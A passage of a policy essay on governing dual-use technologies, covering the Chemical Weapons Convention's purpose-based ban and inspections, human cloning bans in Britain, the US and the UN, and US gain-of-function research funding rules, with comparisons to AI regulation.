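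The Convention also gave companies a reason to want their country to join, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. Before the US Senate voted in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

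The treaty on biological weapons, by comparison, has banned them since 1975 but has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed system of checks. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the rejection partly to worries about companies' confidential information, although American officials also said that the checks would not catch determined cheats. Governments banned both kinds of weapon, but only the chemical treaty got routine inspections, so industry support may have mattered more for the inspections than for the ban.

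### A ban on purposes

The Convention forbids members to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. The official text, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines any toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The chemical's type and quantity must also fit the stated purpose. The Convention contains no list of forbidden substances. National laws such as Kiribati's repeat the list of permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical attack.

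A definition by purpose covers chemicals nobody had thought of when the treaty was written. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent, which was not then on any of the treaty's lists. The attack was still an illegal use of a chemical weapon. Members added Novichok agents to the strictest list the following year.

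But an inspector cannot see what a company intends, so the Convention uses three lists, called schedules, to set duties for particular chemicals according to their danger and civilian uses.

| | Civilian use | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Almost none | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection only; inspections |
| Schedule 2 | Limited | Declarations and inspections above set amounts; no trade with non-members |
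| Schedule 3 | Large-scale industry | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year per plant; possible inspections above 200 tonnes per site; end-use certificates for exports to non-members |
| Unlisted | Varies | Still banned as weapons; some plants must be declared |

Phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, shows how this works. It probably caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, and industry now uses large amounts of it to make plastics. Suppose a company makes 5,000 tonnes a year and uses all of it to make plastic. The company must report this to its government, which passes the information to the OPCW, and inspectors may visit to check that the plant matches the declaration. If the company meets these duties, it can keep making phosgene indefinitely. But if someone there sets aside one kilogram for use as a weapon, that kilogram is illegal, even though it is far below any reporting threshold.

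Even Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets conditions under which a laboratory may make a small amount of nerve agent, for example to test gas masks. The Convention's absolute ban applies to the purpose, and its conditional duties make it possible to check whether members are obeying that ban. The EU's nudification ban similarly combines a forbidden purpose with conditions.

Tear gas is the hardest case for a definition by purpose. Police may use it to control a riot, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare, as the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* explains. Countries must declare which riot control agents they hold but do not have to accept regular inspections. The OPCW therefore cannot check that the agents are used only for policing, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025). In 2021, OPCW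 members closed a related gap by deciding that police may not spray drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl. Russian forces had used a drug of this type to end a theatre siege in Moscow in 2002, and more than 120 hostages died.

The Convention binds governments, which must then pass laws binding companies and individuals. In November 2025, all but four countries belonged to the OPCW, but 62 of its 193 members had no such laws or only partial ones. More than 80 countries had industrial sites subject to inspection in 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015). The OPCW planned 200 inspections of industrial sites in 2025, 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027, so most sites can go years without a visit.

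### What happens when a country cheats

Governments have destroyed every stockpile they declared. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, and the United States destroyed the last of it in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. NACWC's *Information About the Convention* gives 2012 as the latest deadline the treaty allowed, so the United States finished 11 years late. It did the work openly and under inspection, so the delay was hardly cheating.

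Syria is the worst case of cheating by a member. It joined in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It joined under American and Russian pressure and to avoid air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). It then declared some weapons and let international teams destroy them, but hid others. UN and OPCW investigators concluded that government forces later used sarin and chlorine in attacks that killed or injured thousands (L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). Syria and Russia denied this. Chlorine is not on any of the convention's schedules because it is so common in industry, but the chlorine attacks were still illegal because the convention defines chemical weapons by purpose.

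The OPCW repeatedly reported that Syria's declaration was inaccurate and incomplete. Syria had named 26 locations, but the organisation believed there were about 100 more (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). The OPCW can suspend a member's rights, recommend collective measures and refer grave cases to the United Nations (NTI, *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*). But only the Security Council can order sanctions or force, and Russia used its veto there to protect Syria.

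Members finally suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, the Oman Observer reported. No member had received this penalty before, according to Newsday. It was a minor penalty for a government fighting for survival. The United States had punished Syria more severely by firing missiles at its military sites in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018, but neither the treaty nor the Security Council had authorized the strikes.

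Inspectors gained real access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. They visited 19 sites in 2025 and concluded that the old government had deliberately hidden important parts of its programme. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria had regained its voting rights the month before.

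Scholars disagree about how the chemical attacks in Syria affected the taboo. Price (2013) argues in *Taboo or not taboo* that the outcry over Ghouta strengthened it, since both sides denied using gas and Syria joined the treaty. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* questions this, because the threatened air strikes never came and few of the people responsible seemed likely to face trial. Price was writing two months after Ghouta, before most of the later attacks. Those attacks show that a government can publicly call gas unacceptable and still use it when it expects to go unpunished.

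Russia's war in Ukraine shows a different weakness, which is that the OPCW cannot open an investigation on its own authority. Ukraine (2026) says it has recorded more than 12,500 incidents in which Russian forces used hazardous chemical munitions. Russia denies breaking the treaty. Independent laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the tear gas CS in samples that Ukraine had collected near the front line on three occasions. But Ukraine had asked only for help in identifying the chemicals, so the OPCW had no mandate to say who had used them (Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*).

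Members do have a stronger tool, the "challenge inspection", which any of them can demand of another at 12 hours' notice. The accused country cannot refuse, and only a vote by three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council can stop it. In the treaty's first 25 years, nobody asked for one, perhaps because an accuser that found nothing would be embarrassed and might face a challenge in return. Members have instead punished Russia by voting it off the Council. In November 2026, Russia failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row, with 46 votes, according to the Ukrainian report УНН's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026).

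### Comparisons with AI

Wasil and colleagues studied the OPCW and four other arrangements for controlling dual-use technology, and their main lesson for an international agreement on AI is that a ban needs inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons treaty and then secretly employed over 50,000 people in a weapons programme that became known only when scientists defected. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement might need inspections of data centres, access to code, and challenge inspections like those in the Convention.

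They also recommend giving countries a reason to join an AI body. It could share safe applications with its members, as the OPCW helps its members with peaceful chemistry. They are more cautious about enforcement, because the OPCW depends on the Security Council, which deadlocked over Syria. They ask which actions an AI body should be able to take by itself, but do not answer.

The comparison with AI has limits. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that bans on weapons tend to last when governments see the weapon as horrible compared with its military value, and when they can agree on a clear limit and check that others keep it. Military AI fits several of these conditions poorly. It is useful for many tasks, so armies are unlikely to give it up altogether. A system's behavior also depends on its software, which the owner can change after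 inspectors leave, whereas a chemical plant is much harder to convert quickly.

Another difference is how much governments agree about the danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers use the history of arms control, cites the argument that the world was united in its response to Hiroshima but is not united on AI. Gas also united governments to some extent. Negotiators in 1925 had seen what it did to soldiers, and those who finished the Convention had seen pictures of the thousands of Kurds whom Iraq gassed at Halabja in 1988. The negotiators in 1899 had seen no such attacks, but their governments did not yet have the weapons they were giving up.

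The Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, an approach that would be hard to copy for the most capable AI models. It works for phosgene because plastics makers and weapons makers use the chemical for different purposes, and a weapon also needs shells or sprayers that an honest company has no reason to own. A frontier developer may intend only to sell a useful assistant and still release a model that helps someone else kill. A ban on models intended for mass murder would not cover that developer. The Convention deals with honest companies through declarations and inspections, and American laws on frontier models have so far adopted mostly the declarations.

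## Human cloning

On 24 February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned an adult sheep, Dolly. Within days, President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for attempts to clone human beings and gave a national bioethics commission 90 days to advise him. In June the commission recommended making it illegal to create a child by cloning. Almost every government that spoke on the question over the next eight years agreed. Britain passed a ban in 13 days, but Congress never passed one, and the United Nations gave up on a treaty.

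Clinton's order had almost no effect on researchers. The bioethicist Leon Kass (1998) points out in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* that the government was not funding any research on cloning humans. Since 1996, Congress had also barred the health department from funding research that created human embryos.

### One technique, two purposes

Scientists made Dolly by replacing the nucleus of a sheep's egg with one from an adult ewe's udder cell, then placing the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. Almost all of an animal's genes are in the nucleus, so Dolly was a nearly exact genetic copy of the donor ewe. According to Kass, the scientists used 277 eggs and implanted 29 embryos to get one live lamb.

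With human cells, the same technique could serve two purposes. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the cloned embryo in a woman's womb so that she could have a child. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists keep the embryo in the laboratory for a few days and then remove its stem cells, which destroys the embryo. Stem cells can grow into many kinds of tissue. Researchers hoped to clone embryos from patients with diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's, because a patient's immune system would not reject tissue with the patient's own genes (Congressional Research Service, *Human Cloning*, 2006).

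Almost nobody defended reproductive cloning. Research cloning had medical researchers and biotechnology companies on its side and opponents of abortion against it.

### Britain bans one kind and licenses the other

Britain already licensed work with human embryos. A 1990 law allowed scientists to study embryos for up to 14 days, for listed purposes, with a licence from a national authority. In January 2001, Parliament added research into serious diseases to the list. The authority refused to license reproductive cloning, so the system in effect banned it, much as Illinois's licensing rule does with AI therapists.

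That ban depended on the 1990 law's definition of an embryo, which included the words "where fertilisation is complete". Cloning involves no fertilisation, so the ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, argued in court that the law did not cover cloned embryos. The High Court agreed on 15 November 2001. The Alliance objected to research cloning, but the ruling also meant that anyone in Britain could try to clone a child without a licence.

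The government introduced a bill six days later, and it became law on 4 December. UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001) creates a single offence, placing in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation", with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The Act's operative text never uses the word "cloning". Lord Hunt, the health minister who presented the bill, said that such terms meant different things to different people in a fast-moving science (Hansard (2001)).

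Baroness Knight, a Conservative, complained in the same debate that Parliament was rushing through a law because of "one rogue scientist", an Italian fertility doctor who wanted to clone babies. She also thought the bill was too narrow, because it would not stop anyone from putting a cloned embryo into an animal or an artificial womb, or from exporting one. She wanted a ban on making cloned embryos at all. Hunt had already said that research cloning might lead to treatments for serious diseases and that the government would allow it under strict safeguards.

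Higher courts later reversed the High Court's ruling, and the reversal brought cloned embryos back under the licensing system. In August 2004 the authority let a team at the University of Newcastle clone human embryos for research. A 2008 law replaced the 2001 Act with a broader rule that doctors may implant only embryos made from an egg and sperm, with unaltered DNA. The law lets ministers make an exception for procedures that prevent serious mitochondrial disease, a group of inherited disorders, and Parliament approved such an exception in 2015. Those procedures move nuclear DNA from one egg to another, a step similar to cloning, but the child has two genetic parents and is not a copy of anyone.

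### Why Congress passed nothing

In January 1998 a Chicago scientist, Richard Seed, said that he intended to clone a human being. Senate Republicans proposed a ban on both reproductive and research cloning, and Democrats proposed a ban on reproductive cloning only. The Republican bill got 42 of the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. Nobody then tried to pass the Democratic bill. The biotechnology industry officially supported it but made no effort to get it passed, according to *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*, an account by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that regrets the failure. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had co-sponsored the Democratic bill, told colleagues that there was no urgency because "no reputable scientist wants to clone human beings".

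By 2001 several people were promising to clone a human. That July, the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to ban cloning for both reproduction and research. It did so again in February 2003, by 241 to 155, after rejecting a ban on reproductive cloning alone by 231 to 174. The Senate did not vote on either House bill. In March 2002, a total ban and a ban on reproductive cloning alone were each a few votes short of a majority in the Senate.

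According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), supporters of the total ban argued that nobody could enforce a partial one, because once laboratories held cloned embryos, a doctor could implant one in private. Kass wanted to ban all cloned embryos for this reason, though he had no objection in principle to research on them beyond any he might have to embryo research in general. Critics replied that a total ban would hold back medical research. It would also have blocked imports of products derived from cloned embryos, so Americans might have missed out on treatments developed abroad.

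Both sides wanted to ban reproductive cloning, and they could have done so if either had accepted the other's bill. Each side probably refused because it preferred no law to the other's. People who believe that an embryo is a human life see a partial ban as official permission to create lives and destroy them, while people hoping for a cure object that a total ban criminalizes research that is currently legal. If both groups rank the options this way and neither has enough votes alone, neither bill passes, even if everyone strongly opposes cloning a child.

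Britain avoided this problem partly because it already had a licensing authority that could supervise research cloning. The United States had no effective system for licensing private laboratories and fertility clinics. Abortion also divided American legislators by party much more sharply than British ones.

Congress has still not passed a ban. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has claimed since at least 2001 that nobody may try to create a child by cloning without its permission. Some legal scholars doubt that the FDA has this authority, because its claim requires treating a cloned embryo as something like a drug. The closest thing to a federal ban is therefore a licensing requirement that a court might strike down. In 2015, seven states clearly banned both reproductive and research cloning, and ten banned reproductive cloning but allowed research cloning, according to The New Atlantis'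 *State Laws on Human Cloning* (2015). Most states had neither rule.

### The United Nations settles for a declaration

The same disagreement prevented a treaty. One group of countries, led by Costa Rica, wanted to ban all human cloning. Another, led by Belgium, wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each country set its own rules on cloning for research. In November 2004, after three years of talks, they gave up on a treaty and agreed to work on a non-binding declaration.

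The *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* calls on countries to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Countries that oppose research cloning can read this as a total ban, while countries that permit it can read the ban as covering only the incompatible forms. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it.

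Few of the countries that voted against the declaration were defending reproductive cloning. When a UN committee approved it in February 2005, Britain opposed it but called reproductive cloning "an abhorrent prospect" (United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005)). Singapore complained that those who wanted to ban medical research had hijacked a unanimous concern about reproductive cloning. Norway, which prohibited both kinds of cloning at home, voted no because it saw no merit in a non-binding declaration. In 1998, a smaller group of European countries had signed a binding ban on cloning human beings, so a treaty was possible among governments that agreed on its scope.

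### Kass and Nussbaum on disgust

Kass, who later chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, made the best-known case for taking disgust at cloning seriously. He accepts that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people have come to accept some things that once repelled them. But in crucial cases, he writes, repugnance expresses a "deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". He argues that few people could fully explain their horror at father-daughter incest, sex with animals, cannibalism, rape or murder, but that this doesn't discredit it. Kass puts cloning in the same group and concludes that widespread revulsion is initial evidence that something is wrong, so people who want to allow cloning should have to prove their case.

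Kass also gives reasons for his opposition. A cloned child cannot consent to a dangerous experiment. People would always compare the child with the original, whose life would seem to set the pattern for the copy. Choosing a child's entire genetic make-up turns having children into a kind of manufacturing and gives parents a control over the next generation that he calls despotism. Only the first of these reasons depends much on whether the technique is physically safe. His opposition is therefore consequence-insensitive, as many opponents of particular uses of AI also report theirs to be in surveys.

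The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004), in *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, replies that nearly all his examples involve harm to someone who has not consented. The law can forbid rape and murder because of what they do to the victim, whether or not anyone finds them disgusting. Mutilating a corpse may be the one exception, and she thinks people should argue about that case instead of assuming that their revulsion is wise.

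Nussbaum's larger objection is that people have felt disgust at Jews, mixed-race couples, gay men and disabled people. Kass must either say that this disgust was also wise, which would be monstrous, or admit that disgust is sometimes wrong. He would then need a way to tell good disgust from bad, and Nussbaum says he never gives one. Disgust is also an unreliable guide to serious wrongs, since racism and greed have damaged many societies without disgusting most of their members.

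Nussbaum thinks these errors follow from the nature of disgust. Drawing on research by Paul Rozin, one of the psychologists behind the study of genetically modified food, she describes disgust as a fear of contamination. People refuse to eat even a sterilised cockroach, so the feeling is not a reliable sign of danger. She argues that people are uncomfortable about having animal bodies and project that discomfort onto groups with little power. She thinks anger at a wrong is different because it rests on a claim about harm that other citizens can examine. She concludes that disgust alone is never a good reason to make something illegal.

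Kass could answer that disgust at a procedure is not disgust at a group of people. But a cloned child would be a person, and a law based on the repulsiveness of cloning might teach others to find that child repulsive. Kass could also answer that he trusts repugnance only in crucial cases, which brings back Nussbaum's question about how to recognise one. The natural way is to look for reasons behind the feeling, as Kass does when he writes about manufacture and control. If those reasons are good, they can support a ban without the disgust, and if they are bad, the history of disgust gives little ground for trusting it instead. Nussbaum's argument does not refute those reasons, so it leaves open whether cloning should be legal.

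### A ban based on safety

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission had already supported a ban without appealing to disgust. Its *Recommendations of the Commission* argues that human cloning would expose a child to unacceptable risks. The commission thought these risks might be enough to justify a temporary ban, even if people had a fundamental right to try to have children this way. If human cloning worked as well as it did for Dolly the sheep, and each donor supplied ten eggs, one birth would take eggs from about 28 women and the implantation of 29 embryos, and the child might still be ill.

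The commission also considered psychological harm to the child and damage to moral and religious values, but it found people too divided on these issues for it to reach a conclusion. It therefore recommended that the ban expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it, and that an oversight body report on the science and public opinion before then. It also wanted the law written narrowly, so that it would not interfere with cloning animals, cells or human genes.

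Kass criticized this as a failure of nerve. He argued that if safety is the only agreed objection, no objection will remain once the technique improves. He also asked whether the country really needed a new federal law just to protect babies from bodily harm. The safety argument supports a licence about as well as a ban, because the FDA, which judges safety and effectiveness, could refuse every application until the evidence was good enough.

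But the safety argument may hold for longer than Kass allowed. He also points out in the article that nobody can ethically find out whether human cloning works, because the first attempts would be experiments on children. Animal studies can reduce the doubt but not remove it. However, doctors went ahead with in vitro fertilisation (IVF) despite the same problem, and the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

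In 2002, all the members of Bush's council who voted, including Kass, opposed reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about why, with some concerned mainly about safety and others about various moral objections. A legislature can likewise pass a ban that half its members support out of disgust and half out of caution, and you could not tell from the vote which feeling mattered more.

### Which explanations fit

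Salience explains these laws better than sympathy for an identifiable victim, because nobody had suffered the harm they were meant to prevent. In December 2002, Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. It never produced any proof, and the baby probably did not exist, but the vivid story was enough to prompt bills. By mid-March 2003, legislators in 21 states had introduced 47 bills to ban cloning, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bills to ban human cloning multiply in states* (2003).

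Disgust was widespread, and Kass lists "grotesque", "revolting" and "repulsive" among the words he heard most often. Disgust may explain why so many people wanted a ban, but it cannot explain why the outcomes differed. People in London, Washington and the UN all found reproductive cloning abhorrent, yet only London passed a national ban. In Washington, no such law got through the Senate.

The explanation based on weighing benefit against harm fits Britain best. Parliament banned reproductive cloning, which offered little to most people, but allowed licensed research on cloned embryos because it might lead to cures for diseases. The House of Representatives did not make this distinction, because many of its members believed that no medical benefit could justify destroying an embryo. Calabresi and Melamed would have classed such destruction, on the members' view, as a harm for which the law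 sets no price.

Organised interests mattered mostly when a bill affected both reproductive and research cloning. No industry made money from cloning babies or lobbied to protect it. The biotechnology industry opposed only the bills that would have stopped its research, and anti-abortion groups lobbied for those bills. A ban on reproductive cloning had almost no opponents, but few of its supporters cared about it more than about research cloning.

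Reproductive cloning was also unusually easy to define. The British offence takes 15 words, whereas the European Commission needed about 135 pages to explain eight bans on AI practices. Genetic tests could show whether a child was a copy of someone else, if the family agreed or a court ordered them. This helps explain how Britain could legislate so fast. But a clear definition only made a ban easier, not likely, since the United States had equally simple wording available and did not use it.

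### Cloning as a precedent for restraint

Some people who want to slow AI development cite cloning as evidence that societies can turn down a powerful technology. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful AI systems for at least six months. The institute wrote that society had paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, and gave human cloning as an example. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, had listed cloning among similar examples in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*.

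The record gives them some support. Nearly 30 years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned human being exists, even though no global treaty forbids it and many American states have no law against it. Several people tried or said they would, and the first to succeed would have become famous. The technique has also improved, and a human clone looked more feasible after Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned two macaque monkeys. Kass predicted one reason scientists would hold back: a researcher who broke a ban could not publicly take credit. Professional disapproval can also keep researchers from claiming credit where there is no ban.

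The main objection is that the world gave up very little by forgoing reproductive cloning. Kass himself expected few people to want it, since it was expensive, required repeated surgery to obtain eggs, and offered most couples no advantage over having a child the usual way. It also would not have made a country richer or better armed than its neighbours. People did not give up research cloning, which was more valuable. Britain licensed it, American companies and universities pursued it, and in 2013 a team in Oregon took stem cells from cloned human embryos. By then researchers could make similar cells from adult skin, so even research cloning had a substitute.

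Like cloning, IVF disturbed many people, including Kass, but infertile couples badly wanted it, and both Britain and the United States allowed it. Britain licensed it. The American government declined for years to fund research on it, but private clinics offered it anyway, and by the late 1990s the country had more than 200 clinics for assisted reproduction.

Cloning is therefore decent evidence that scientists and governments can hold back from something that brings fame but little profit or power. It is weak evidence that they would hold back from advanced AI, which companies and armies expect to bring a great deal of both. A single violation could also do more harm with AI. If one doctor had secretly cloned a child in 2005, the child might have suffered, but the ban would still have prevented most of the harm it was aimed at. A ban on an AI system capable of causing a global catastrophe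 could fail completely the first time someone broke it.

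## Gain-of-function research on pathogens

An accident at a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses could start a pandemic. Even so, for more than a decade the United States government mostly reviewed the riskiest experiments instead of banning them. The ban it announced in July 2026 ended government funding for the research but did not make the research illegal.

### What people are afraid of

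Gain-of-function research alters an organism so that it gains a new ability or improves an existing one. Much of this work is uncontroversial. For example, vaccine makers adapt flu viruses to grow well in eggs, and researchers adapt human viruses to infect mice so they can test drugs on the mice.

A few experiments raise fears because they might make a pathogen deadlier or help it spread among people. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) defines the most worrying pathogens as those that might spread easily and kill many of the people they infect, and that are not already circulating among humans. Few laboratories work on them. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals in 2017.

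### From the bird flu dispute to case-by-case review

In 2011, news spread that Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. An American board that could only give advice asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would help someone repeat the work. The board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in 2012. The Dutch government went further and required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his final paper abroad.

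Flu researchers voluntarily paused gain-of-function research for about a year. In February 2013, a month after they resumed, the US government released two policies on research with H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins (Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*). The policies attached conditions to federal funding.

The next trigger was a series of mistakes at government laboratories in 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, the CDC sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). That October, the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Kawaoka told NPR that he would start no new projects and would consult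 officials about experiments already under way (*U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research*, 2014).

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department set up a panel to review proposals one at a time. The panel covered projects that the department might fund and that could reasonably be expected to create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. It could recommend funding a project, refusing it or adding safeguards. It reviewed only three projects in its first five years, which critics took as a sign that the definition was too narrow.

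In May 2024, the Biden administration announced a broader policy for all federal funders. COVID-19 and concerns about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, China, prompted the policy, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Researchers and their institutions would assess the risks, and the funding agency would then review their assessment.

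Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus, though he complained that the public would learn too little about the projects under review. Scientists who worried about impeding useful research were also largely optimistic (Zimmer and Mueller, *The New York Times*, 2024). The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

### From review to a funding ban

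The day before, President Trump signed an executive order replacing it. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defined this as research that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

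Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work (*Implementation Update*, 2025). In a second notice in June, NIH said it would terminate projects in countries of concern such as China, suspend the rest, and grant no exceptions. Grant holders had 12 days to check their own research.

According to Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards by the end of July, at least 22 of them for work on tuberculosis. An NIH official had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. But studying how the bacterium resists drugs can fall under the third of the order's seven outcomes.

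The order had given officials 120 days to write a permanent policy, but they took more than 14 months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing". When the policy appeared, NIH's director called it the first "explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)).

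The text of the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is less absolute than that. It keeps the seven outcomes, with small changes, and bars funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of them. But the research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", and a footnote says that its possible contribution to medicines and vaccines should be weighed against those consequences. Adapting a virus to mice, for example, changes which species it infects, but whether the ban applies depends on how someone judges the wider danger. The policy therefore moves part of the old case-by-case weighing into the definition of what is forbidden.

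A project that might produce one of the outcomes goes to a new independent board. Previously, the funding agencies ran the reviews themselves. The board can recommend funding if it is satisfied that the experiment, with any changes, will stay outside the ban. Research needed in a declared emergency or critical to national security can get a faster review. If a project already under way seems to have breached the ban, the lead scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

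Lipsitch said possible readings of the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), quoting *Science*). The agencies had until mid-November 2026 to publish detailed guidance. According to a Chinese translation of the *Science* report, NIH said meanwhile that 40 projects would stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis.

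### Funding conditions as an instrument

| Year | Trigger | Instrument | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Bird flu papers | Voluntary halt | Researchers who joined it |
| 2014 | Accidents at federal laboratories | Pause in new funding | Applicants for federal money |
| 2017 | End of the official risk review | Case-by-case review | Projects the health department might fund |
| 2024 | COVID-19 and the Wuhan studies | Broader review (replaced before it took effect) | Recipients of federal money |
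| 2025 | COVID-19 and a new president | Suspension of funding | Recipients of federal money |
| 2026 | The 2025 order | Funding ban, with review of borderline cases | Recipients of federal money, and partly their privately funded work |

Governments like funding conditions because they can impose them quickly. A president can tell agencies what to pay for without asking Congress, but the next president can reverse the decision just as fast, as happened in May 2025. A laboratory that doesn't want the money can also ignore the conditions, which is why Clinton's order on human cloning changed so little. Funding conditions could reach much of the gain-of-function research that people feared, because the government was paying for it.

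The 2026 policy uses disclosure and liability to support a ban, and it tries to reach research that the government doesn't fund. A university that takes any federal money for the life sciences must check all its research in the field and report dangerous privately funded projects every year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Funding contracts must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording makes it easier to sue under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and lets whistleblowers bring cases and keep a share of the money.

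A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. The policy itself states that stopping all such research would require a statute. A separate federal programme requires every laboratory, public or private, to register before handling pathogens on a government list, but it was not designed to assess most gain-of-function experiments.

Congress has done little. In December 2022 it barred the health department from funding research in countries of concern on pathogens of pandemic potential. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would create an independent board to oversee federally funded life sciences research. A Senate committee approved the bill in the previous Congress, but the full Senate never voted on it (Washington Examiner, *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee*, 2025). The committee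 approved it again in July 2025, by 11 votes to 2 (Herrin, *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*). AIP's bill tracker listed no further action as of May 2026 (*Risky Research Review Act of 2025*, 2025). Florida went further in 2023 by banning research likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens, regardless of who funds it.

### Why review lasted so long

Officials thought the research might save lives. When NIH announced the 2014 pause, it said that these studies showed how pathogens interact with people, helped scientists judge which new ones could cause a pandemic, and informed preparations for one (CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*). If scientists know which changes help a bird virus spread among mammals, for example, they can look for those changes in samples from farms.

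Possible benefits would not rule out a narrow ban that left most vaccine and surveillance work alone, but such a ban was hard to write. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Paul accused NIH of having funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led its infectious disease institute, denied it. Paul was using a broad definition of the term, while Fauci was using the narrow one from the 2017 rules. The 2024 policy replaced the vague phrase "gain of function" with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health), but the 2025 order brought the old phrase back. The biosafety specialist Gigi Gronvall raises a deeper problem, which is that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results.

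The deaths that the research might cause were also only predicted. Between 1975 and 2016 there were more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens, including a smallpox outbreak linked to a British laboratory and three SARS outbreaks in Asia. These accidents caused a modest number of deaths in total.

Scientists were well placed to defend review. They sat on the advisory boards, and NIH both funded the research and helped oversee it. They could also shape the rules, and the 2024 policy was narrower than a proposal from the year before. But in 2014, one group of scientists called for limits on creating new pandemic pathogens, while another formed to defend the research. The vague definition of gain-of-function research probably made the second group larger, because microbiologists who would never work on pandemic flu had reason to fear that it might include their own experiments.

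### The case for stopping and the case for continuing

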